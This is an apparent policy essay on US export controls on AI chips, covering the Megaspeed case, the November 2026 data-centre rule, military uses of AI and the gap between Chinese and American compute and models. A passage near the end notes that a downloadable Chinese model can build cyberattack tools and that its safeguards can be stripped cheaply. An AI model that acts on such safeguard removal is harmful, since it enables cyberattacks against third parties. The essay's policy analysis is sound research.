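All three routes come up in the case of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rented Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia to Chinese customers. It began as a spin-off of 7Road, a Chinese gaming company. US investigators have examined who owns it and whether it smuggled chips into China, according to *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026). Under the 2023 test, sales of AI chips to Megaspeed needed a licence if its ultimate parent was Chinese, even if every chip stayed in Malaysia. If its parent was not Chinese and it did not smuggle anything, its business could have been legal. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it follows all applicable laws on shipments.

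The US inquiry into Megaspeed began in 2024. In May 2025 the Commerce Department asked Nvidia for records of its sales to the company, and in June Nvidia put Megaspeed on its own no-sell list. At about the same time, BIS agents inspected Megaspeed and interviewed one of its senior executives. Later that year, Singapore police confirmed that they were also investigating the company. But BIS did not put Megaspeed on the Entity List, so other suppliers had no public warning.

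The case became a political crisis in November 2026. Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on 12 November, after the disclosure of an affair with a former Megaspeed executive whom US officials suspect of spying for China. China has denied the allegation (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*). Nvidia's board reinstated Huang on 23 November, after President Trump urged it to (Peck, 2026, *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO*).

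The business newsletter The Information has reported that Huang's ties to the executive enabled more than $7 billion of Nvidia chip sales to China. That would be about 200,000 chips at the H100's release price. Even if correct, the figure doesn't show how many chips were smuggled, because "sales to China" could include chips that stayed in Southeast Asia and were rented to Chinese customers. No one has proved that the relationship led Nvidia to break the law.

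Hours after Huang's return, BIS moved to add Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the Entity List. They now need a licence for everything subject to US export rules, with a presumption of denial. BIS cited a "significant risk" that the companies were or would become involved in diversion. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) points out that BIS did not say any diversion had occurred.

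Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, questioned whether the listing would stop Megaspeed from buying AI chips. In similar earlier listings, BIS had added a footnote extending the restrictions to foreign-made goods that depend on US technology. It left the footnote out for Megaspeed, even though TSMC makes Nvidia's chips in Taiwan. BIS rejected the criticism. Its spokesperson said it was now illegal to export any advanced AI chip to Megaspeed, wherever the chip was made, and a Commerce official added that existing rules gave BIS authority over all such chips.

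BIS seems to be right about the most important chips. Its foreign direct product rule for AI chips applies to every destination, so a Taiwanese-made H100 is subject to US rules whether or not the buyer is on the Entity List. The listing then adds the licence requirement. McGuire's objection is stronger for slower chips that fall below the AI chip thresholds, because without the footnote the listing may not cover some of those made abroad.

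The delay is harder to defend. BIS acted 17 months after Nvidia had stopped selling to the company. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent publicly blamed Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and said other departments had been pushing for the listing. Trump defended Lutnick, saying he was being careful not to upset China. If so, the trade truce affected the enforcement of existing rules as well as the writing of new ones.

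### The data-centre rule of November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published its rule on remote access on 19 November 2026, a week after Huang's resignation, and the rule took effect the same day. The Information had reported on 12 November that the Commerce Department was already finalising it, so the scandal may have affected the timing more than the content. BIS said the rule was meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the restrictions on shipping chips.

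BIS regulates the supply of chips, rather than simply reversing its 2009 opinion and declaring that renting out a chip is an export. The new rule covers data centres anywhere outside the United States that provide more than 12 million total processing performance (TPP) to Chinese companies, or to other companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent's headquarters are in Macau or a D:5 country. A company needs a licence to export, re-export or transfer AI chips if it knows that they will be used in such a data centre.

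To compare a data centre with the threshold, an operator adds up the TPP of the chips that these customers can use.

| Chip | TPP of one chip | Chips needed to exceed 12 million |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 4,992 | 2,404 |
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,824 | 759 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,912 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |

Nvidia sells many of its Blackwell chips in racks of 72. At 36,000 TPP per chip, each rack has about 2.6 million TPP, so a data centre with five racks exceeds the limit.

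This threshold is low by the standards of the largest AI developers. With 760 H100s, the 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP training run from the earlier example would take more than ten years. But the same chips could train a smaller model, with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens in about three weeks. The 2,400 chips in the Kuala Lumpur example would have been more than three times the threshold.

The threshold is an aggregate, so it appears to cover all of a data centre's Chinese customers together. If ten Chinese start-ups each rent 100 H100s in the same data centre, their total of 1,000 exceeds the limit, although none comes close to it alone.

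An operator also can't avoid the rule just by dividing the chips between buildings. BIS counts "linked data centres" together, meaning sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a single whole. Two linked sites with 500 H100s each for Chinese customers would together exceed the limit. Morrison Foerster advises companies with several sites to consider whether BIS might count them together, and whether to separate the computing power that serves Chinese customers from the rest.

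A Chinese company could still rent 700 H100s from each of 20 unconnected operators. It would struggle to train one large model on them, because training requires the chips to exchange data constantly and the links between the sites would be far too slow. Inference is easier to spread out, since each site can run its own copy of a model and serve different users. The rule is likely to restrict training more than inference.

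### What operators and exporters have to do

The licence requirement depends on what the exporter knows. In US export law, knowledge includes being aware that something is very likely, and a company can't protect itself by deliberately not asking. A server maker that sells 5,000 H100s to a new Malaysian operator will probably want to know who the operator's customers are. But it will often have to rely on the operator's answer, and the operator may not know who ultimately owns a customer.

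The rule also applies when an operator later changes who uses the chips. Suppose an operator in Thailand buys 2,000 H100s to serve local banks, and a year later wants to rent 1,000 of them to a Chinese company. BIS would require a licence for that change, even if the operator had no part in the original export. A seller also can't avoid the rule by building the chips into a foreign-made server, because the usual exemption for products with only a small share of American content doesn't apply.

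Data centres that were already providing this much computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Those that continue without one may "face future export restrictions". Operators already have the chips and may not need to import anything to keep renting them out, but most will want newer ones eventually, so the threat could still affect them.

It is less clear whether BIS can treat the earlier rentals as violations. Morrison Foerster says the rule makes "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of data centres that already served Chinese companies. An operator could answer that BIS said in 2009 and 2014 that its regulations did not cover such services. That would not be a defence if the operator had bought the chips through false statements, or if it was Chinese-owned and the exporter had no licence.

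The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose the videos or products to show a user. It also lets some shipments already on their way go ahead within 30 days. BIS is taking public comments until 19 January 2027 and could still change the threshold or the definition of linked data centres.

### Five more countries, and some confusion about the rule

The same document contains the separate licence requirement for AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. This requirement applies regardless of who the customers are, so a supplier needs a licence to send chips to a Malaysian-owned data centre even if it serves only Malaysian hospitals. The exemption for American-owned buyers in these countries does not appear to cover the data-centre control, so if an American cloud company in Malaysia rented 1,000 H100s to Chinese customers, its supplier would still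 need a licence.

Some early news reports mixed up the two requirements. The new data-centre control is aimed at data centres outside the arms-embargoed countries whose customers come from those countries. Sales to data centres inside the embargoed countries already needed a licence, but the summary of Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, describes restrictions on sales to data centres "in arms-embargoed nations". The other requirement falls on whoever sends chips to or within the five countries, but *US blacklists Megaspeed* describes it as requiring data-centre operators there to get a licence before exporting chips to customers there. The data-centre control applies far beyond those five countries, in France or Japan for example.

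The two requirements support each other. BIS can check a buyer in Malaysia before the chips arrive, when it has the most influence over what happens to them. Where exports need no licence by default, BIS relies on exporters to notice suspicious customers. The drawback is that BIS will have to review many harmless sales in Southeast Asia with the same limited staff.

### The Chip Security Act and the Remote Access Security Act

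BIS cannot tell from the Entity List or the data-centre rule where a chip is after delivery, and the Chip Security Act is meant to help with this. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for AI chips sent abroad. The mechanism would have to allow, as far as practicable, reliable checks on whether someone had illegally diverted the chip.

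The department could choose the method, such as requiring chips to confirm their location electronically or requiring regular audits at the buyer's site. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the bill calls for "periodic" audits rather than random ones. An operator who knows when the inspectors are coming can prepare. This is a fair criticism, though the department could still make the audits unannounced. Rehman also considers a year too long to wait. Chips exported in the meantime could add up to a large stock, since the world's AI computing power has been more than doubling each year.

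The Chip Security Act is close to becoming law because it is in the annual defence bill, along with the AI OVERWATCH Act. OpenAI and other leading AI developers support the package. The scandal at Nvidia also helped. On the day Huang resigned, House Speaker Mike Johnson said there was a growing consensus on limiting chip exports, according to Reuters' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns in blow to AI boom* (2026).

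The House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS explicit authority to control remote access to American technology, by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026. The act has less momentum than the three chip bills included in the defence bill, and it will have to be reintroduced if it does not become law before this Congress ends in January 2027.

The November rule does part of what the act's supporters wanted, but the act would also give BIS authority over remote access itself. BIS currently regulates the supply of chips to foreign data centres, so its new control does not seem to cover a Chinese company that rents chips inside the United States, where nobody has exported anything. The act would let BIS cover those rentals. It would also give BIS a firmer legal basis for acting against an operator abroad that already has all the chips it needs.

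## Do armed forces need these chips, and do the controls reach them?

US officials wanted the largest possible lead in AI, but they defended the 2022 and 2023 chip rules mainly on military grounds. In the 2023 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security warned that China could use the chips in supercomputers to develop nuclear and other advanced weapons. The bureau also warned that China could use the chips to train AI models that could improve the design and use of weapons.

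Both dangers are plausible, but they involve very different numbers of chips, so a rule that stops a company from assembling 100,000 chips may not stop an army from getting 16.

### How many chips each use takes

Most military uses of AI involve running a finished model, which takes far less hardware than training one. The table gives rough orders of magnitude.

| Use | Hardware |
|---|---|
| Recognising a target from aboard a drone | One small processor |
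| Translating messages, searching images, suggesting targets | One to a few dozen servers |
| Cracking passwords, probing networks | A few servers, or more for faster results |
| Simulating a missile's airflow | Dozens of chips |
| Simulating a nuclear explosion in detail | A supercomputer |
| Training a leading general-purpose model | A cluster of around 100,000 chips |

A server with eight H200s has 1,128 GB of memory, enough for a model with 1 trillion 8-bit parameters. An army needs many servers to analyse thousands of hours of drone video, but it can spread them over several sites and add them gradually.

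Engineers use simulations to test a weapon without building it. These simulations often need 64-bit numbers, which AI chips process much more slowly than 8-bit or 16-bit numbers. In April 2026 an institute at a Chinese university rented at least 24 A100s to simulate structures and fluids, according to AsiaOne's *Military-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show* (2026). At 64 bits, 24 A100s have about 0.5% of the speed that BIS uses to define a supercomputer.

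*算力缺口「相當大」！美國會年度報告* (吳, 2026) reports that Chinese military bodies have also sought Nvidia chips for nuclear simulation. But China designed working warheads decades ago on machines slower than a single H100, so better chips would refine an ability it already has.

Password cracking suits GPUs because each guess is independent of the others. In January 2024 a Chinese cyber unit asked for servers with A100-class GPUs that could run hashcat, a widely used cracking program, according to WireScreen's *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026). (The PLA is the People's Liberation Army, China's armed forces.)

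The controls largely don't reach drones. An H100 draws 700 watts, far too much for a small aircraft. Nvidia's Jetson AGX Orin, a module for robots and drones, draws at most 60 watts and has a TPP of about 1,100, below every 3A090 threshold. Developers train a drone's recognition software in a data centre, but a model that only has to pick out vehicles is small enough to train without a large cluster.

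### Maven in the Iran war

The US military's Maven Smart System combines intelligence from many sources and helps officers choose targets. It runs on software from the American company Palantir. When the United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026, Maven helped them strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. After a month the total was 13,000, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026).

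The computing power behind Maven isn't public, but a rough calculation suggests that an army could do much of this work with little hardware. Suppose a model with 1 trillion parameters read a million tokens (a couple of thousand pages) about each of the first day's 1,000 targets. At 2 FLOP per parameter per token, that would take 2 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP, which about 58 H100s running at 40% of peak speed could do in a day. Images and video would add to this, perhaps by a lot, but the total would still be tiny compared with the 100,000 H100s in the earlier training example.

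On the first day of the war, a strike hit a girls' school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children. US officials have confirmed American involvement to several news organisations, but the Pentagon had not published its findings by late November. Media reports attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. An unreleased Pentagon review reportedly also blamed cuts to the staff who work to prevent civilian harm (IBTimes UK, *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike*, 2026). Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (Outlook India, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, 2026).

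These accounts are compatible. Chennamkulath (2026) writes in *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* that the site had changed and nobody had adequately updated the intelligence record. Software can work exactly as designed and still pass on an old record, and officers who handle hundreds of targets a day have little time to notice the mistake. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk lies in whether anyone checks the answer afterwards.

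The war also raises doubts about how much an army gains from faster targeting. By July the American commander in the region had reportedly told Washington that the list of targets was mostly exhausted, yet Iran was still fighting in November. Speed might matter more against an opponent with hundreds of moving ships and aircraft, which is what China would face in a war with the US Navy.

### Chinese military purchasing records

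The Chinese armed forces publish many of their smaller purchases to attract bids from commercial suppliers, and American researchers have collected these records for years. *Silicon Twist*, an early study by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, came out in 2022, a few months before the general controls began. CSET searched 66,000 purchase records from 2020 and found 24 contracts for 97 AI chips. Nearly all the chips were American designs, and CSET found no orders for high-end Chinese ones.

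Probably none of the 97 chips needed an export licence, and none of the seven suppliers was on a US control list. The researchers compared a crackdown on individual middlemen to "whack-a-mole" and proposed restricting chips by their technical features instead, which BIS did that October. They had also warned that an embargo on chip exports to China would hurt the American chip industry, and BIS's rule came close to an embargo on the fastest chips.

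A later study, *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), draws on more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from 2023 and 2024. The army wanted software to track underwater objects by sonar, create deepfakes, and control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Most budgets were small and many deadlines were three to six months away, which suggests experiments rather than major weapons programmes. The researchers couldn't tell which requests had led to working systems.

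*The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, an April 2026 article by McFaul and Bresnick, reports hundreds of requests for advanced American-designed AI hardware between 2023 and 2026. In May 2025, for example, a military laboratory asked for 16 H100s for research on electromagnetic and infrared modelling. In July 2024, a unit asked for 10 million core-hours of supercomputer time from a supplier that could also provide Nvidia GPUs. That is a modest amount of computing, which 18 server CPUs with 64 cores each would deliver in a year.

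WireScreen, a company that sells data on Chinese businesses, analysed more than 3,800 military and government procurement records from 2019 to 2025. More than 540 of them specified a chip model. The A100 appeared in 177 records, the A800, a version of the A100 with slower links between chips, in 70, and the H100 in 58. The largest contract, worth about $55 million, was for a cluster of 474 servers at the National University of Defense Technology, which has been on the Entity List since 2015. That is about $116,000 per server, less than half the release price of eight H100s, so the servers probably had fewer or cheaper chips.

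WireScreen says in its title that the army "has been acquiring" the chips, but most of its evidence seems weaker. The Wire China's *How the PLA Has Tried to Get Around Chip Export Controls* points out that the records don't show whether controlled chips ultimately reached the military. Tenders are evidence of demand, and some of them failed.

Reuters found firmer evidence in 2026. Northwestern Polytechnical University, which works on missiles and military aircraft and has been on the Entity List since 2001, recorded buying two H200s in October. It paid 874,700 yuan (about $130,000) for the pair, or nearly twice the H100's release price for each chip. The chips went to the management school, so they may have had no military use. In January the university's cybersecurity school had also awarded two contracts, worth about $66,000 each, for seven months' use of eight-H200 servers to adapt AI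 models.

### Why an army may get what it needs anyway

Chinese military units keep asking for Nvidia's chips in their tenders, although many tenders also require Chinese technology. These requests are evidence against Jensen Huang's argument that the Chinese army doesn't need the chips and "simply can't rely" on them.

Critics of the controls argue more convincingly that an army needs so few chips that no realistic enforcement can keep them out. If each of the 540 records had been for one eight-chip server, the total would be 4,320 chips, or about 3% of the median estimate of the number smuggled into China in 2024. Classified purchases would add an unknown number. But even if enforcement stopped 90% of smuggled chips, the rest could supply an army that had first claim on them.

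The army can also rent GPU time. Its Joint Logistics Support Force awarded the Chinese company Paratera a contract for this worth about $2.8 million. Military users send their work over a network to chips in a commercial data centre in China, so customs officers have nothing to intercept. BIS's remote-access rule of November 2026 doesn't apply because it covers data centres outside China.

The controls have still made it harder for military buyers to get chips. WireScreen found failed tenders, shortages and a growing use of shell companies. Some military buyers asked for Nvidia chips inside servers from approved Chinese brands, which made the purchase look domestic. The frequent requests for A100s, a 2020 design, could equally mean that the controls kept better chips scarce or that the A100 is good enough for what these units do.

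Finished models also need less hardware as developers make them more efficient. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, makes this point about industry in *Two Loops*, warning that even successful controls on training may not stop China from benefiting when it uses open models in its factories. The same could be true when an army's intelligence office uses such models.

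### Limiting the civilian developers

Supporters of the controls can accept nearly all of this. They argue that the army gets its best models from civilian companies, and that those companies need large clusters, which are much harder to smuggle or hide than a few servers. If the controls slow the companies down, the army will have weaker models, however many servers it has.

The first step of this argument is well supported. McFaul and Bresnick found military requests for models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and others, including one for a DeepSeek-based system to command groups of unmanned vehicles. Over six months in 2025, dozens of military procurement documents requested tools based on DeepSeek's models, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*.

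The US military also gets its AI models from commercial developers. *Trump Admin Admits to Using Grok to Bomb Iran* (Akram-Boshar, 2026) reports that the US government, in a lawsuit over one of Elon Musk's data centres, said it had used his company's AI to enable strikes on Iran. If the Pentagon relies on commercial models, the Chinese army probably can't do much better by training its own.

The current H200 policy requires exporters to certify that the chips are not for military use, but certification does little good if a Chinese internet company trains a model on the chips and the army later adopts the model.

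DeepSeek trained its models on American-designed chips, but it had stockpiled chips before export controls limited its access, according to a Pentagon report quoted in California Insider's *5 Key Findings from the Pentagon Report on China's Military*. The Chinese army's use of DeepSeek therefore shows that American-designed chips have helped it, but not that the controls can prevent such help.

Many military tasks also don't need the best model. The laboratory that asked for 16 H100s wanted to run models with 70 billion and 32 billion parameters, which at 16 bits per parameter fit on two H100s and one H100 respectively. Their developers had already published these models, so later export controls can't take them back.

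For cyber operations, where a better model matters more, the controls have not kept Chinese developers far behind. According to the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), an American developer reported in September 2026 that the newest model from China's Zhipu could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Mythos Preview, an American model considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. Zhipu is on the Entity List and has reportedly used Huawei's chips for training. Anyone can download the model, and removing its safeguards costs a few thousand dollars in computing.

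A five-month lag might still matter to an army that adopts new software quickly, and the deadlines of three to six months suggest that the Chinese army is trying to do so. The lag would make little difference to an army that takes three years to put a system into service.

### What evidence would settle it

Researchers could test the critics' claim about direct access with records of delivery and payment instead of tenders. They could also compare how often tenders for controlled chips failed before and after October 2022, using tenders for ordinary servers as a baseline. If failures rose only slightly, the controls would have done little to limit what the army can buy.

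Testing the argument about civilian developers would require knowing which models Chinese military units use and how soon after release they adopt them. The number of chips that developers such as DeepSeek have for their next models matters a great deal if units switch to new models within months, but makes little difference if they still run 70-billion-parameter models from 2025.

A Western laboratory could measure the value of a better model without access to Chinese secrets by giving older and newer models the same tasks, such as finding ships in satellite images or breaking into a test network. If the newer models were only slightly better at finding ships but much better at breaking into networks, that would suggest that limiting civilian developers protects much more against cyberattacks than against better targeting.

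The public evidence so far supports the critics' claim that export controls can't keep a few thousand chips from the Chinese army. The military case for the controls therefore depends on slowing Chinese AI developers in general.

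## Have the controls slowed Chinese AI?

Nobody can observe how Chinese AI would have developed without the controls, so any estimate of their effect needs a comparison, such as what Chinese companies bought before the rules tightened or how fast American companies grew in the same years. These comparisons are rough because Beijing itself restricted imports of American chips, American technology companies multiplied their spending, and smugglers got around the rules.

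The evidence suggests that the controls have greatly limited China's computing power but have affected the quality of its best models much less.

### Compute

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts the US share of the AI compute sold since 2022 at 72% and China's at about 10%, based on customs records and estimates of China's own production.

Chinese companies can probably use more than 10%. Customs records list a chip under the country that imports it, so H100s that a Chinese company rents in Malaysia count as Malaysian. Smuggled chips are hard to count. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought in 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, about a third of China's total, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The Federal Reserve (2026) also treats its data on Chinese systems as a lower bound, because they include only systems that researchers have verified. Even if China had twice the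 estimated amount, the United States would still have more than three times as much.

China's earlier purchases give a rough idea of how much of this gap the controls caused. In 2023 Nvidia said that China had historically provided 20% to 25% of its data-centre revenue. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026. If China bought a fifth of those, it would get 4.6 million, more than twice its stock at the end of 2025. The real loss is probably smaller, since Beijing would have limited imports anyway and American demand has grown so fast that China's share would have fallen. But even a quarter of the 4.6 million would exceed what Huawei is likely to make this year.

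Individual data centres differ even more. Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia is one of the largest in China. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, used satellite images to estimate that it has roughly 7% of the computing power of Colossus 2, Elon Musk's site in Tennessee. Such images show cooling equipment, from which Epoch AI's researchers estimate how much power the chips can draw. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the site at 81,000 H100-equivalents, a little less than the original Colossus had in September 2024. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, updated in late November 2026, gives 1.475 million for the American site, which would reduce Horinger's share to about 5.5%.

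Horinger can supply 170 MW to its computing equipment. That is about 2,100 watts per H100-equivalent, roughly twice what an H100 needs. China has plenty of electricity, so this inefficiency matters less there than it would in Tennessee.

### Chinese chips

Huawei sells more AI chips than any other Chinese company, under the name Ascend. Epoch AI estimates that it made 800,000 in 2025 and will make 1.5 million in 2026, which agrees with a Wall Street Journal report of Huawei's own plans. The 2026 chips come to about 880,000 H100-equivalents, less than 4% of Nvidia's output. Even at the extreme of the estimate most favorable to Huawei, the share would be 6%.

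Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950, performs about 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, half as many as Nvidia's 2022 H100. At 4 bits, Nvidia's B300 is almost seven times as fast as the Ascend 950. The gap is smaller for inference. The 950DT, the version with faster memory, has a memory bandwidth of 4,000 GB a second. If it costs about $20,000, as Epoch AI assumes, it provides as much bandwidth per dollar as a $40,000 B300.

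SMIC, which makes most of Huawei's new chips, can't buy EUV lithography machines. Its best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, compared with 224 million for the TSMC process behind Nvidia's Rubin. There is no reliable public figure for SMIC's yield, the share of its chips that work, but Huawei's designs suggest it may be low. The Ascend 910C, Huawei's best chip of 2025, had two pieces of silicon of about 665 square millimetres each, many of which reportedly came from TSMC. For the 950, Huawei reduced each piece to about 400 square millimetres.

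Yield falls exponentially with area, because a larger piece of silicon is more likely to contain a defect. If SMIC got a 70% yield on a 137-square-millimetre phone chip, the same density of defects would give

0.7<sup>400/137</sup> ≈ 35%

for a 400-square-millimetre piece and 18% for a 665-square-millimetre one. So the smaller design would roughly double the amount of working silicon from each wafer. The 70% is Epoch AI's assumption, and manufacturers can rescue some faulty chips by disabling the broken parts, so the calculation is better evidence of why Huawei changed the design than of SMIC's actual yields.

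The tightest limit in 2026 is high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Chinese firms stockpiled about 13 million stacks before the United States restricted sales in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects them to run out this year. Most of Huawei's 2026 chips use old foreign memory or a slower substitute.

| Chip | Memory | Estimated units in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, not HBM | 750,000 |
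| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled or smuggled foreign HBM | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

The figure of 240,000 may be too high because it depends on CXMT, China's largest maker of working memory, and a smaller company, XMC. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reports that no Chinese company was making HBM in volume by late November, and that Huawei had not named the source of the HBM it was shipping. SemiAnalysis expects CXMT to raise its HBM production from 5,000 wafer starts a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 at the end of 2026 and 100,000 at the end of 2028. Epoch AI calculates that even with that growth, Huawei's output in 2028 would be only about 1% of Nvidia's if Huawei used only Chinese HBM.

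The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, is even more pessimistic about Huawei. It says that Huawei's output would still be less than half of Nvidia's if it grew a hundredfold by 2027, which means Nvidia's output is more than 200 times Huawei's current level. Epoch AI's figure is about 25 times for all of Huawei's 2026 chips, but nearly 200 times for only those with Chinese HBM. Much of the disagreement may therefore be about whether to include stockpiled, smuggled and slower memory.

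US officials have also underestimated Huawei. Kessler's upper estimate of 200,000 chips for 2025 was a quarter of Epoch AI's later estimate. Much of the 2025 output used foreign parts, so a forecast based on what Chinese factories could make would have left that output out.

Huawei's roadmap calls for doubling the speed of its chips with each of the next two generations. The company presented an accelerated version of this roadmap in September (Somala and Bye, 2026, *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*). Since SMIC's manufacturing process will improve only slightly, Huawei has to get most of the speedup by putting more silicon into each package. In late 2028, its Ascend 970 should come close to the speed of Nvidia's B200, which came out four years earlier.

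Huawei also tries to make up for slow chips by connecting more of them. It links 384 in one fast network, compared with 72 in an Nvidia rack, and plans to link 8,192 by the end of 2026. In the larger system, data between distant chips must pass through shared links that can become congested. Huawei hasn't published measurements that would show how much this slows the system.

### Models

The best open-weight models, which anyone can download, are Chinese, so researchers often measure China's progress by comparing them with the best American models, which are closed. Sebastian Raschka, a machine-learning researcher, did this in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* with scores from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Epoch AI combines many tests into one index. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests hacking skills, and its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models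 on Cyber?* compares China's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro with older closed models of similar ability.

| Measure | Lag of the best open models |
|---|---|
| General tests, 3 December 2026 (Raschka) | About 3 months |
| General index, average since January 2026 (Epoch AI) | 4 months |
| Hacking, 2026 (AISI) | 4 to 7 months |
| Hacking, October 2026 (Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*) | 6 to 7 months |

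The measured lag depends heavily on which tests are used. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a gap of 4 to 6 months on public ones but 8 to 10 months on private ones. Developers can tune models to public tests, and the questions sometimes end up in the training data. Nathan Lambert, an American researcher who follows open models, writes in Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* that closed models are more robust and useful than open models with similar scores. The true gap is therefore probably closer to 8 to 10 months.

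These comparisons leave out unreleased models. American developers sometimes hold back their strongest models, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, and Chinese developers may do so more often. *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier* (Fedasiuk, 2026) argues that China's most powerful models are unlikely to remain free to download. If so, open models will become a worse guide to what Chinese companies can do.

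The gap also hasn't clearly widened as American compute has pulled ahead. AISI found a lag of 6 to 10 months in hacking through most of 2025, so that gap has shrunk. Lambert calls it surprising that the top closed models did not increase their lead, given the difference in compute.

### How a small model gap fits with a large compute gap

Compute in the largest data centres doubles about every seven months. If models improved only through more compute, a country with a seventh of the leader's compute would be nearly three doublings, or about 20 months, behind. The measured lag is less than half of that, so Chinese developers must be making up for much of the missing compute in other ways.

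One is efficiency. DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, reported that it trained its V3 model of December 2024 on 2,048 H800s in about two months. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token. At 6 FLOP per parameter per token, training it on 14.8 trillion tokens took

6 × (37 × 10<sup>9</sup>) × (14.8 × 10<sup>12</sup>) ≈ 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP.

DeepSeek's V3 matched or beat Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model on many tests, although the Llama model took about 11 times as much compute to train. The Llama model was released five months before V3 and uses all of its 405 billion parameters for every token.

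DeepSeek's next model, R1, which became famous in January 2025, is weaker evidence that the controls failed than many people thought. DeepSeek showed how much good engineers could do with 2,048 H800s, fast chips that the first version of the rules had allowed. American companies can also use DeepSeek's methods on far larger clusters, so efficiency alone doesn't explain why the gap has stayed small.

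Another way is distillation, in which a developer sends many questions to a stronger model and trains its own model on the answers instead of working out independently how to produce good ones. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. If each exchange contained 1,000 tokens, the total would be 16 billion, about 0.1% of what DeepSeek used to train V3. Such answers can improve a model that already has general knowledge but can't replace most of its training. The release of Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July revived the dispute, and *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* (Fedasiuk, 2026) treats the practice as free-riding. A developer who relies on distillation can learn only from existing models, so the practice reduces China's lag without letting China take the lead.

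Chinese companies have also trained models on American chips rented abroad. When they publish a model, foreign companies can run it on their own hardware. For example, a customer in Ohio can use a DeepSeek model through an American cloud company without DeepSeek supplying any chips. Bresnick (2026) argues in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* that American infrastructure helps Chinese models spread.

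One training run also takes only a small part of a country's compute. China's stock of about 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 would fill 20 clusters of 100,000. A large Chinese company can therefore train one strong model if it prioritizes the project, but it has less compute left for experiments and serving users. The shortage should affect business more than test scores. China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Epoch AI, though Chinese customers are also less willing to pay for software.

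### What Chinese developers say

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a July 2024 interview that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. DeepSeek said in its December 2025 technical report on V3.2 that the model's general knowledge lagged behind that of the best closed models because it had used less training compute. A month later Justin Lin, then technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that serving customers took up most of his team's compute, while OpenAI could devote a great deal of its compute to research. He put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the American leaders within three to five years at 20% or less.

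In August 2025, however, a Huawei executive said that Chinese chip companies had largely overcome the American curbs, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*. In September 2026 Eric Xu, one of Huawei's leaders, said that Ascend chips now outsell Nvidia's in China (ServerNews, *Глава Huawei*, 2026). Xu may well be right, but Nvidia has been able to sell so little in China that outselling it doesn't show whether supply is sufficient. The same month, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026) reported that Huawei had put off selling its chips abroad because it couldn't meet demand at home.

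Chinese developers and Huawei both have reasons to exaggerate. Developers can blame the chips for a disappointing model, and Huawei wants customers to think it can replace Nvidia. What Chinese companies buy is better evidence than what they say, and it mostly supports the developers. They pay three times last year's price for smuggled or resold H200 servers and have ordered millions of slow Nvidia cards.

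DeepSeek's attempt to train a model called R2 on Huawei's Ascend chips also suggests that Chinese hardware was not yet an adequate substitute. Huawei sent engineers to help, but DeepSeek still couldn't complete a training run and went back to Nvidia. Epoch AI blames Huawei's software, CANN, which is much less mature than Nvidia's CUDA.

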